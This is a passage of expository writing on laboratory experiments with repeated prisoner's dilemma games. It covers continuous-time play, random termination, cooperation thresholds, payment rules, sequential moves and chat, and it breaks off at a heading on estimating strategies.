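In Friedman and Oprea (2012), *A Continuous Dilemma*, pairs of students played for 60 seconds and could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked. They saw each other's current choice, and their earnings accumulated continuously. Another treatment divided the 60 seconds into eight equal subperiods and showed players their partner's choice only at the end of each. In a third, players made one choice for the whole period. Students changed partners after every period.

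A player earned 10 points for a whole period of mutual cooperation and nothing for being exploited. The table shows the median share of the period that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, once behaviour had settled.

| Payoff for exploiting / mutual defection | Free switching | Eight subperiods | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
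| 18 / 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

Players in every treatment knew the game would end after 60 seconds, so backward induction predicts defection throughout. But when they could switch freely, most pairs cooperated within a few seconds and kept cooperating until two or three seconds before the end.

The difference comes from how long a defector can exploit a partner before the partner responds. With free switching, the median response to a defection took about 0.6 seconds, or 1% of the period, whereas with eight subperiods a player had to wait an eighth of the period to respond. With payoffs of 18 and 4, defecting first earns an extra 8 points per period until the partner responds. The total gain is 1 point with eight subperiods and 0.08 points with free switching. After that, mutual defection earns 6 points per period less than cooperation. If the partner would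 otherwise cooperate to the end, defecting pays only in about the last 1.4 seconds with free switching.

A player might still want to defect just before her partner does, which is how unravelling starts. But if she plans to cooperate to the end and responds to any defection, she earns at most 1.5 points less than with perfect timing when there are eight subperiods, and at most 0.12 points less (under a cent, at 5 cents a point) when she can switch freely. If she defects half a period too early, she loses 2.25 points with eight subperiods and 2.94 with free switching. Following an idea from the economist Roy Radner, Friedman and Oprea assume that players do not bother to chase the small gains from perfect timing. If so, fast responses make it safe to wait, and cooperation need not unravel.

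Many other patterns of play also fit this assumption, and Friedman and Oprea chose one that resembled what they had already seen. They then tested it in new sessions with two to 60 subperiods and payoffs of 18 and 4. Cooperation never got started with two or four subperiods and rose almost to the free-switching level with 60, closely following the predictions.

Dividing the same 60 seconds into more subperiods also makes each one shorter. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would cooperate as much over 60 rounds of half a minute each, although the theory treats the two games as the same.

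### What a drop at the end shows

In the later supergames of Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round treatment, 88% of first-round choices were cooperative, compared with 3% of last-round choices. People who help others unconditionally would still cooperate in the last round, as would people who mistakenly think cooperation pays in every round. Most of these participants therefore understood that the last round was different.

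Players could still stop cooperating for different reasons that produce the same drop in cooperation. A selfish player stops because her partner can no longer reward or punish her. A conditional cooperator stops if she expects her partner to stop. For example, the inequality-averse player with α = β = 0.5, who needs to be 78% sure of the other's cooperation, defects in the last round if she thinks a third of partners will defect.

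Cooperation in the last round is somewhat more informative, because it cannot earn anything more from the current partner, but it does not prove generosity when people may meet again. In Mao and colleagues' exit survey, some persistent cooperators mentioned the other player's earnings or fairness, but others said that cooperating made sense because the experiment was so long.

One-shot games provide a baseline for cooperation when there are no later rounds. Cooper and colleagues found that people cooperated more in every round of a ten-round game than in one-shot games, but that a significant share cooperated in both. They concluded that neither reputation building nor altruism could explain the whole pattern. Cooperation may not require uncertainty about the partner's type either. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues (2015), also described in Embrey and colleagues' appendix, first movers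 could see how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have reduced cooperation if it depended on that uncertainty, but cooperation increased.

Anujit Chakraborty varied how quickly the rewards shrank over the rounds, because selfish and unselfish players should respond differently. The working paper, *Motives behind cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, estimates that 40–49% of participants were selfish and finds that the unselfish motive that best fitted the data was a wish for high combined earnings. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* separates the motives within individual players by telling them in each round whether it is the last.

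## Repeated games that end at random

Experimenters can stop players from reasoning backward from a known last round by letting chance end the game. After each round, a die roll or a computer draw decides whether the same pair plays again, and everyone knows the continuation probability δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method, random termination, in 1978. In the experiments below, both players choose simultaneously in every round.

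### From an endless game to a random draw

In the theory of infinitely repeated games, players value later rounds less than earlier ones. A player with a discount factor of 0.75 values a point in the next round at 0.75 of a point now, a point in the round after that at 0.75², or about 0.56, and so on. Ending the game at random produces the same weights. If every round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, a player in the first round has a 75% chance of reaching the second and a 56% chance of reaching the third. A point in the second round is therefore worth 0.75 points in expectation, and a point in the third is worth 0.56.

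The probability has to stay constant. A player in round 20 then faces the same future as a player in round 1. Counting the present round, she can expect to play

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

rounds, which is two rounds if δ is 1/2, four if it is 3/4 and ten if it is 0.9. Actual lengths vary a great deal. With δ = 3/4, a quarter of supergames end after one round and about 13% last more than seven.

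An obvious objection to random termination is that every session must end eventually. Jiang, Puzzello and Zhang (2021), in *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?*, quote Reinhard Selten and colleagues, who wrote in 1997 that play cannot continue "beyond the maximum time available". If players were certain that the game could not pass a particular round, backward induction would apply again. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) reply that players have no reason to be certain about any particular round, and that cooperation does not drop at the end of sessions with random termination. Players may still suspect that the true chance of continuing is a little below the announced one. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore trust comparisons between treatments more than conclusions that depend on the exact value of δ.

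### How much patience and confidence cooperation takes

Suppose Anna plays the standard matrix with Ben, who cooperates until she defects and then defects for good. Theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If Anna always cooperates, she expects 40/(1 − δ) points. If she defects at once, she gets 50 now and 25 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

40/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

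which simplifies to δ ≥ (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.40. Defecting gains her 10 points once and loses her 15 in every later round, and she can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so selfish players cannot sustain mutual cooperation if δ is below 0.40. This is the equilibrium threshold.

Ben might instead be someone who always defects. Anna then loses 13 points by cooperating in the first round (12 instead of 25), after which both defect. If she thinks the two kinds of partner are equally likely, playing grim trigger herself is at least as good as always defecting when

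15δ/(1 − δ) − 10 ≥ 13,

or δ ≥ 23/38, about 0.61. Above this value cooperation is risk dominant, in a simplified game where these are the only two strategies.

The same comparison shows how confident Anna must be for any δ. If she believes with probability p that Ben plays grim trigger, she is indifferent when p times her gain against that strategy equals (1 − p) × 13. With δ = 3/4 she expects three later rounds, so the gain is 3 × 15 − 10 = 35 and p is 13/48, or 27%. She needed the same confidence in the four-round game with a known end, because three rounds follow the first there too.

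The table repeats the calculation for the three payoffs from mutual cooperation that Dal Bó and Fréchette used in their experiment.

| Mutual cooperation pays | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Confidence needed, δ = 1/2 | Confidence needed, δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Cooperating never pays | 81% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 27% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 16% |

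The payoff to an exploited cooperator does not affect the equilibrium threshold. If that payoff fell from 12 points to 0 in the standard matrix, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 0.40, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.70 and the confidence needed to cooperate at δ = 3/4 to 42%.

These figures are all for selfish players. The inequality-averse player with α = β = 0.5 would cooperate with a reliable partner even in a one-shot game, but she minds exploitation more than a selfish player does. If she applies the same preferences to every round, she needs 57% confidence in her partner at δ = 1/2, less than a selfish player needs, but 37% at δ = 3/4, which is more.

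### Random endings compared with known ones

Raising δ gives players more reason to protect their future payoffs, but it also makes the game longer, and people might cooperate more in longer games for some other reason, as they do in games with a known end. To separate the two effects, Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared games that ended at random with games of known length. The random games had δ equal to 0, 1/2 or 3/4, and the known lengths matched their expected lengths of one, two and four rounds. If a player's partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, matching the lengths also holds constant how confident a selfish player must be that her partner plays grim trigger before she will do so herself.

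The participants were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the random games, a participant rolled a four-sided die in public after each round. Dal Bó matched players by two-sided rotation. These are the cooperation rates from the fourth supergame of each treatment onward:

| Expected length | Round | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 9% | 10% |
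| Two rounds | 1 | 31% | 13% |
| Two rounds | 2 | 26% | 7% |
| Four rounds | 1 | 46% | 35% |
| Four rounds | 4 | 35% | 11% |

In the last round of the games with a known end, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. They also cooperated less in the first round than people in the random games did, so they must have anticipated the end. When Dal Bó asked people in an additional experiment to guess the length of the random games, 93% gave the correct number or a lower one, so overestimating the length doesn't explain the gap.

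Dal Bó also used two payoff matrices that differed only slightly. Selfish players could sustain mutual cooperation only if δ was at least 0.54 with the first matrix and 0.45 with the second, so at δ = 1/2 they could do so only with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first matrix and 19% with the second. In one-shot games, cooperation was slightly more common with the first matrix, so the second did not simply encourage more cooperation in general. Still, 19% is low. Although mutual cooperation was an equilibrium with the second matrix, a selfish player needed to be about 88% sure that her partner would cooperate before it was worth cooperating herself.

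A random ending may matter less in groups. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey cites a public goods experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues in which contributions were no higher overall with a random ending than with a known one. Contributions did fall more from the first round to the last when the end was known.

### Equilibrium is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested whether people learn to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. Their 266 students at New York University each played 23 to 77 supergames under one treatment, with a new random partner for each supergame. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round.

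| δ | Mutual cooperation pays | Confidence needed | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Cooperating never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first supergame, the higher continuation probability made no consistent difference to cooperation. Across all supergames, cooperation was more common where players needed less confidence, with one small exception.

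Cooperation rates in different treatments diverged as players gained experience. Where selfish players could not sustain cooperation, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in supergames that began within the first ten rounds of the session to 5.5% in those that began around the 115th round. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. Where cooperation was also risk dominant, the rate rose from 47% to 71%, but in three of those nine sessions fewer people cooperated in the last supergame than in the first. Only the most favourable treatment, with δ = 3/4 and a payoff of 48, produced high cooperation in every session.

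The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, including some one-shot games. By the seventh supergame, 49% of players cooperated in the first round if cooperation was an equilibrium and 14% if it was not. Cooperation varied widely among the treatments where it was an equilibrium. In one treatment by Matthias Blonski and colleagues, δ was 0.75, above the 0.5 needed for equilibrium, but cooperation was very low. Compared with mutual defection, a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times as much as each player gained from mutual cooperation, so she needed to be 80% sure that her partner would cooperate for it to be worth the risk. In a treatment by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues with δ = 0.875, she needed to be only 5% sure, and cooperation was very high. Most of the pooled participants came from experiments that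 Dal Bó or Fréchette had helped to run, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

Experienced selfish players therefore seem to cooperate only when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but even then they can't be sure that their partner will cooperate. Defection above the equilibrium threshold doesn't show that players are impatient or irrational, because they may only doubt their partner.

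### How many supergames, and how long

Roth and Murnighan had people play one supergame at each value of δ. First-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as δ went from 0.105 to 0.895. Inexperience alone could explain this small effect, although participants also faced a programmed strategy and only the best player received a prize. Using the pooled data, the survey estimates that with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, the same change in δ would raise first-round cooperation by about 14 percentage points in the first supergame, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

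Researchers must therefore balance the length of supergames against their number. Dal Bó and Fréchette ended each session with the first supergame to finish after 50 minutes of play. People played up to 77 supergames at δ = 1/2 and up to 47 at δ = 3/4. Re-matching people at random after each supergame allows more supergames than a rotation does, and the survey found that first-round choices did not differ between random re-matching, perfect strangers matching and rotations.

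Random variation in supergame lengths is harder to deal with. According to the survey's estimates, a player is about 6 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating after a supergame of 15 rounds than after one of five, even though past lengths don't help predict the next one. She is 12 points more likely to do so if her last partner started by cooperating. Cooperation rates in two sessions with the same δ can therefore diverge because one had a few long supergames early on. Researchers can draw the lengths in advance and use the same sequence in every treatment, so that differences in length don't favour one treatment. They should also use several sequences, since a single sequence might encourage unusually high cooperation.

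### Playing in blocks

Random termination gives researchers little data on late rounds. With δ = 3/4, only 42% of supergames reach round 4. *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) proposed having people play in blocks. The computer draws the ending as usual but does not announce it until the block is over. If a game ends after round 2 of a four-round block, the pair still plays rounds 3 and 4, then learns that only the first two count. If the game has not ended, the pair starts another block.

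In round 3, Anna does not know whether the game has already ended, but her choice counts only if it hasn't. In that case the chance of another round is still δ, so her incentives are the same as under ordinary random termination. In the block design, as in the strategy method, players make choices that may never count, but they respond to one actual history instead of several imagined ones.

Fréchette and Yuksel compared blocks with three other methods. The first was ordinary random termination. In the second, players were certain to play four rounds, with payoffs shrinking by 25% per round. Payoffs then stayed constant, and the game continued after each round with probability δ = 3/4. The third method also began with four certain rounds and shrinking payoffs, but each player then chose once between grim trigger and constant defection. Players were paid what their chosen strategies would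 have earned against each other in the rest of an endless game.

The 192 students played 12 supergames in which mutual cooperation was an equilibrium (threshold 0.29), then six in which it was not (threshold 0.86). The table shows first-round cooperation.

| Method | Equilibrium possible | Equilibrium impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random termination | 75% | 20% |
| Four-round blocks | 61% | 18% |
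| Shrinking payoffs, then random termination | 53% | 25% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then one final choice | 68% | 18% |

Cooperation dropped sharply under every method when it stopped being an equilibrium, although the order of the conditions never varied, so experience could have contributed to the drop. Levels of cooperation differed between methods more than theory predicts. Players faced the same trade-off between present and future under all four methods, yet they cooperated least under the method with the longest expected games, at seven rounds. Researchers should therefore not directly compare cooperation in blocks with cooperation under ordinary random termination in another experiment.

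The method with one final choice had failed by the last three of the 12 supergames. Players' final choices no longer depended on what their partner had done in the first round, so those choices no longer rewarded or punished anyone, and cooperation fell during the first four rounds as it does in games with a known end. Blocks had a smaller problem. Cooperation rose slightly when a new block began, as in the restart effect, but this disappeared with experience.

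Jiang and colleagues tested different methods in a setting where doubts about the ending should matter more. They had 118 students trade goods for tokens, nearly always in groups of ten. The tokens had no value of their own, so a person should accept them only if they expect others to accept them later. If everyone knows which period is last, backward induction predicts that nobody will accept them.

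The continuation probability was 0.9. Some groups played with ordinary random termination, and others played a block of ten periods followed by random termination. A third set played exactly ten periods, with payoffs shrinking by 10% each period, and then received a final payment based on their trading prices. Theory predicted output of 10 units per producer in the first of two markets. Average output was 9.5 with ordinary random termination, 9.8 with the ten-period block and 7.7 with the fixed ten periods.

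Trade did not collapse under any method, so the fact that a session can't go on forever seems to matter little in practice. It is less certain that a fixed length leads to lower output, since one of the four fixed-length sessions settled at only 4.5 units while the other three averaged 8.7.

### Which rounds to pay for

Experimenters usually pay for all rounds. This reproduces the endless game if players care only about their expected earnings. But a risk-averse player values an extra dollar less the more she has already earned, so she will care less about later rounds.

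Paying only for the last round avoids this problem. Round t is the last with probability (1 − δ)δ^(t−1), so each round has δ times the weight of the one before it, as in the endless game. Players are paid for just one round, so they cannot accumulate earnings. Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, prove that last-round payment is the only scheme that reproduces the players' incentives for every such game, whatever their attitude to risk.

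Paying for one round picked at random looks similar but changes the game. The first round is always among the candidates, while a late round is a candidate only if the game lasts that long, and then it competes with many others. With δ = 3/4, the chances of payment are:

| Payment rule | First round | All later rounds together |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | 25% | 75% |
| One round at random | 46% | 54% |

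Suppose mutual cooperation pays 32 and Anna's partner plays grim trigger. If Anna defects at once, she gains 18 points in the first round and loses 7 in each later round. If she is paid only for the last round, her expected gain is 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 and her expected loss is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, so she should cooperate. If she is paid for a random round, the gain is 8.3 and the loss 3.8, so she should defect. Chandrasekhar and Xandri show that, in the first round, paying for a random round makes the future worth at most half of what it should be, and less than 30% if δ is 0.95. They also cite a count by Yaron Azrieli and colleagues in which 37.5% of experiments in leading journals paid for one or more rounds at random and 56% paid for all.

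In 2013, Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues compared payment rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People behaved similarly whether they earned money for all rounds or only the last, which suggests that risk aversion matters little at ordinary laboratory stakes. Their analysis also confirmed that paying for a random round does not reproduce the endless game. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette advise against ever paying for a random round. They recommend paying for all rounds unless there is a reason not to, because most earlier experiments did so. The case for last-round payment is stronger when stakes are high, or when the experiment is about saving or sharing risk.

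These rules apply to rounds within a supergame. When people play many supergames, the experimenter can still pay for one chosen at random, because the rounds within it are already weighted correctly.

### When the partner's strategy is known

In a game between two people, a player may defect in the first round because they doubt their partner or because they don't see that cooperation earns more in the long run. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the doubt, along with any concern for the other player, by having 100 Californian students play against a computer they knew used grim trigger. The screen showed the computer's choice for the current round before the student decided. The students still had to weigh the immediate gain from defecting against later losses.

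Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, defecting against a cooperator paid 120, and mutual defection paid 30. With these payoffs, a student should cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and defect throughout if it was below. Each student played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7.

First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate a much weaker response in games between people, which suggests that doubt about partners explains much of the difference. At δ = 0.7, 24% of first choices were defections, although cooperating was worth 250 points on average and defecting 190. Across all values of δ, students cooperated in 48% of first rounds when they should have done so in 33%, and only two students played optimally throughout. Neither generosity nor doubt about partners can explain the excess defection at δ = 0.7 or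 the excess cooperation overall.

Students made two main kinds of mistakes after the first round. Fifty-two percent of them cooperated at least once after defecting earlier in the same supergame, which could only lose them points because the computer would never cooperate again. Some may have been checking that the computer really followed its rule, but 24% did it in three or more supergames. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round, which Duffy and colleagues call sniping. Sniping does not raise a player's score on average when δ is above 0.5, because the chance that the game is about to end is the same in every round.

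In a game between two people, a researcher might mistake sniping for a loss of confidence in the partner. If a player defected after three rounds of mutual cooperation, neither player's choices would contradict that explanation. The students who sniped probably understood the rules, since those with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking sniped more often and cooperated less often after defecting.

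## Move order within repeated games

In the randomly ended games described so far, both players chose at the same time. A player who defected may have feared being the only one to cooperate, or may not have wanted to cooperate at all. If one player moves first in every round and the other sees that move, the second player no longer has this fear, and the payoffs and continuation probability stay the same.

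### Why the threshold stays the same

Suppose Anna and Ben play the standard matrix with random termination. With simultaneous moves, either can end a round with 12 points, because each chooses without knowing the other's move. If Anna moves first, Ben can avoid this by cooperating only when she has cooperated, which earns him 40 or 25 points. Anna can still end up with 12, since Ben may defect after seeing her cooperate.

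This order does not change the equilibrium threshold of 0.40. When Anna cooperates, Ben can take 50 points now and 25 in every later round, or 40 in every round. He would face the same choice with simultaneous moves against grim trigger. Anna gains nothing by defecting, because Ben would defect in the same round and she would get 25 instead of 50. But mutual cooperation needs both of them, so Ben's incentive determines the threshold.

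Move order does change how confident each player must be that the other will return cooperation. When δ = 1/2, the pair can expect to play two rounds. If Anna cooperates, she earns 80 points on average against a partner who returns cooperation and 37 against one who always defects. If she always defects, she earns 50 against the partner who always defects. Against the partner who returns cooperation, she earns 75 with simultaneous moves but only 50 if she moves first. To do better by cooperating, she therefore needs to be 72% sure that her partner will return cooperation when moves are simultaneous, but only 30% sure when she moves first.

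| δ | Mutual cooperation pays | Confidence needed, simultaneous | Confidence needed, first mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Cooperating never pays | 48% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 30% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 22% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 32% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 18% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 12% |

In the top row, a selfish second mover would defect, so the first mover's figure matters only if some second movers return cooperation against their own financial interest. In the other rows, a selfish second mover gains by returning cooperation, so if Anna knows that Ben is selfish and understands the game, she can cooperate without doubting that he will too.

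### Six treatments in two move orders

Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, tested this with 540 participants in Valencia. They ran all six of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments (see the table above) with both simultaneous and sequential moves. Each participant played 50 supergames under one treatment, with a partner drawn at random from a group of ten for each supergame. In the sequential treatments, the computer assigned first- and second-mover roles at the start of each supergame, and players kept them throughout.

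The table shows cooperation in the first round of the last 20 supergames. The column for all sequential moves combines both roles.

| δ | Mutual cooperation pays | Simultaneous | All sequential moves | First movers | Second movers, after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 3% | 7% | 10% | 44% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 16% | 54% | 62% | 73% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 51% | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 25% | 65% | 70% | 83% |
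| 3/4 | 40 | 79% | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 95% |

Sequential moves raised cooperation by 38 to 41 percentage points in three of the six treatments. In those three, cooperation was an equilibrium, but in the simultaneous game it was worthwhile only for a player at least 38% sure that the partner would cooperate. In the other three, cooperation did not differ significantly between sequential and simultaneous play.

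The treatment with the weakest incentives works as a control. If taking turns made people more cooperative in general, for example by making them think harder about their partner, cooperation should have risen there too, but it rose by only 4 percentage points. The treatment with the strongest incentives is less informative because 96% of players already cooperated with simultaneous moves, leaving little room for an increase. The treatment with δ = 3/4 and a payoff of 40 is better evidence of the effect under strong incentives. Cooperation there could have risen by 21 points but rose by 6, as one would expect if players already needed little confidence to cooperate.

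The gaps between sequential and simultaneous play took time to develop, so a short experiment would have missed much of the difference. With δ = 1/2 and a payoff of 40, sequential moves raised cooperation by an average of 15 points over all 50 supergames and 38 points over the last 20. With sequential moves, cooperation grew with experience in all five treatments where it was an equilibrium, but with simultaneous moves it grew only in the two where players needed the least confidence in each other to cooperate.

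Fear of cooperating alone does not explain everything in the table. Selfish second movers should always return cooperation in the lower five rows and never in the top one, but the observed rates rise gradually. Ghidoni and Suetens traced this to differences between people. A few participants made most of the cooperative replies in the top row, and a few others made most of the defections where returning cooperation was clearly more profitable. First movers did not all follow their financial interest either. Their cooperation rose gradually as it became more profitable, which would happen if some of them particularly disliked earning less than the other player.

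The result also suggests another reason for the high cooperation in Friedman and Oprea's 60-second game. Players who can switch at any moment see their partner's current choice before changing their own, so they are in effect moving in turn. Ghidoni and Suetens argue that this may explain part of the effect, which would otherwise seem to come from fast responses alone.

### Sequential moves compared with chat

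Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, studied only the weakest incentives, with δ = 1/2 and a payoff of 32. Their 280 participants in Vienna either moved simultaneously, moved in turn, or could chat freely with their partner before each simultaneous choice. Selfish players should defect in all three treatments. Kartal and Müller instead assumed that people differ in how much they like to cooperate and do not know how much their partner does. Under that assumption, seeing a cooperative move or reading a friendly message helps players recognise a willing partner.

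The table compares first-round cooperation in the two cities, averaged over all supergames.

| | Valencia | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 6% | 17% |
| First movers | 13% | 31% |
| Second movers, after cooperation | 40% | 62% |
| Simultaneous moves with chat | not tested | 79% |

In Vienna, first movers cooperated significantly more than players who moved simultaneously. Both players cooperated in the first round of 19% of supergames with sequential moves and 4% with simultaneous moves. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but Kartal and Müller found a clear one under incentives where Ghidoni and Suetens found almost none.

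The second movers may explain this. A first mover who cares only about money should cooperate in this game if at least 48% of second movers return cooperation and keep doing so. In Vienna 62% returned it, so first movers earned more by cooperating. In Valencia only 40% did, and in four of the six groups of ten a first mover earned more by defecting. Sequential moves can increase cooperation even where selfish players could not sustain it, if enough second movers are willing to cooperate anyway. It is unclear why Vienna had more of these second movers. People there also cooperated more when moves were simultaneous, and they kept the same role for the whole session, whereas participants in Valencia changed roles.

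Chat increased cooperation far more than moving in turn did. In the first round, both players cooperated in 70% of supergames. When both had written that they wanted to cooperate, they both did so 85% of the time.

Chat probably did more than reduce strategic uncertainty. In Vienna, 62% of second movers cooperated after seeing their partner cooperate. If players had only used chat to say honestly whether they were willing to do the same, both would have cooperated only when two such people were paired, or in about 39% of pairs (0.62 × 0.62). The observed rate was 70%. Kartal and Müller suggest that people may want to repay a partner who proposes cooperation, and that chatting makes them feel less anonymous. Some may also dislike breaking a promise. A researcher who wants to remove doubt about the partner's move without adding these motives should use sequential moves rather than chat.

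### An early comparison

*Comparison of Sequential and Simultaneous Responding, Matrix, and Strategy Variables* (Oskamp, 1974) compared sequential and simultaneous play over 50 rounds with 160 first-year college women. Some played each other, and the rest faced a fixed strategy that cooperated 10% of the time, cooperated 90% of the time, or copied the participant's previous move. Participants cooperated in 56% of rounds overall.

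Cooperation responded less to changes in payoffs when players moved sequentially than when they moved simultaneously. The Valencia figures follow a similar pattern. Across the five treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, it ranged from 16% to 96% with simultaneous moves and from 54% to 93% with sequential moves.

The experiment is weaker evidence on why the order matters. It had only 160 participants for 16 conditions, which combined two payoff matrices, four kinds of partner and two move orders. Oskamp also told participants that they would play 60 rounds, then stopped after 50 to avoid a drop in cooperation at the end. Participants therefore thought they knew which round was last, so selfish players who reasoned backward from it should have defected under either order.

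### Sequential and alternating games

Biologists often study another game, the alternating prisoner's dilemma, in which a donor decides whether to help the other player and then they swap roles. Suppose the donor loses 1 point by helping and the recipient gains 3. Over two turns, each player gains 2 points if both help and nothing if neither does. If only one helps, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 3. Two turns together thus have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

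In both sequential and alternating games, the order of decisions is Anna, Ben, Anna, Ben. In the sequential game, Ben always responds to Anna before the round ends, and the payoffs depend on both moves together. In the alternating game, each act has its own payoff and responds to the partner's last act, and the partner can then respond to it. If a random draw can end the game after any turn, the game may end after Anna helps Ben but before he can help her in return. An experimenter can't turn every sequential game into an alternating one, because each act needs a payoff that doesn't depend on the other player's move. In the standard matrix, for example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 10 points against a cooperator and by 13 against a defector.

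The strategy *win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* (1994) found in computer simulations of evolution that this strategy often wins the simultaneous game, while the alternating game favours generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection.

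Move order affects how Pavlov players recover from a mistake. Suppose two of them are cooperating and Anna defects by accident. With simultaneous moves, Ben switches to defection in the next round, and Anna, whose defection was rewarded, repeats hers. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation. In the alternating game, a Pavlov player helps only if the last two acts were the same. Starting with Anna's mistake, the acts run defect, defect, help, defect, defect, help, and the pair keeps helping only one time in three until another mistake occurs. A generous player breaks such a cycle by forgiving a defection.

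Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether people adapt in this way. According to Frozen Evolution, an evolutionary biology textbook, the players were 58 first-year biology students in Bern who played for money and did not know the theory. Most choices were cooperative in both games. In each game, Wedekind and Milinski classified 30% of the students as playing something like generous tit-for-tat and 70% something like Pavlov.

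Move order affected which strategy earned more. The Pavlov-like players seemed to earn more in the simultaneous game and the generous players more in the alternating game, as the simulations had predicted. But the Pavlov-like players lost less to defectors and exploited cooperators more readily than the pure strategy would, so the simple rule describes them only roughly. The students may have relied on existing habits or had too little practice to learn which strategy suited which game.

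The predictions also depend on which strategies a simulation includes. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, allowed a wider set and found three stable outcomes. In one, everybody always defects, and in another, everybody plays grim trigger. In the third, several cooperative strategies coexist, and the most common is one they call Forgiver.

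### Adding a sequential treatment

When a simultaneous repeated game produces little cooperation, a researcher can run the same game with sequential moves and check how often second movers cooperate after the first mover does. With δ = 1/2 and a payoff of 40, 16% of players in Valencia cooperated when moving simultaneously, but 73% of second movers returned cooperation. So most of the defectors in the simultaneous game were probably willing to cooperate with a partner who did. If second movers had also defected after cooperation, doubt about the partner's current move could not have explained the low cooperation.

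The overall cooperation rate is less useful for this purpose, because a second mover who would have returned cooperation counts as a defector whenever the first mover defects. First movers' choices are also hard to interpret, because moving first changes two things. It makes it more likely that cooperation will be returned, and it removes the chance of earning 50 points by defecting against a cooperator. Either change could raise first movers' cooperation.

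Second movers' replies are also an imperfect measure of their preferences. Someone who returns cooperation only to repay a kindness looks more willing to cooperate than she was in the simultaneous game. When δ is above the threshold, selfish and generous second movers both gain by returning cooperation, so their replies don't distinguish the two types unless players know whether the round is the last, as they do in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*.

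Direct response can also produce few replies to cooperation. In the Valencia treatment with the weakest incentives, six of the 60 participants never met a cooperative first mover, and the others typically met three in 50 supergames.

Changing roles between supergames lets researchers compare how the same person plays as first and second mover. In that treatment, 18 people returned cooperation more than half the time as second movers, but 14 of them cooperated too rarely as first movers to maximize their earnings. Ghidoni and Suetens think such people may particularly dislike risk or earning less than the other player, although 18 people are too few to be sure. In a simultaneous game, they would look much like players who never want to cooperate.

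## Inferring strategies and motives from repeated play

A researcher can ask a second mover in a one-shot game what she would do in each of the two situations she could face. A strategy for a repeated game covers every possible history, and the researcher sees what the player does in only a few of them. Suppose Anna and Ben cooperate with each other for ten rounds. Ben may be always cooperating, playing tit-for-tat or playing grim trigger, because all three strategies lead to the same ten choices when Anna never defects.

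The strategies lead to different choices only after a defection. Suppose Cara's partner defects in round 2 and cooperates in every other round. The table shows what each strategy would do (C for cooperate, D for defect) and what Cara did.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's choice | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
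| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Cara's choice | C | C | D | C | C |

Cara's choices fit tit-for-tat exactly. But people make mistakes, so she could also be an unconditional cooperator who slipped once or a grim trigger player who slipped twice.

### Estimating strategies from choices

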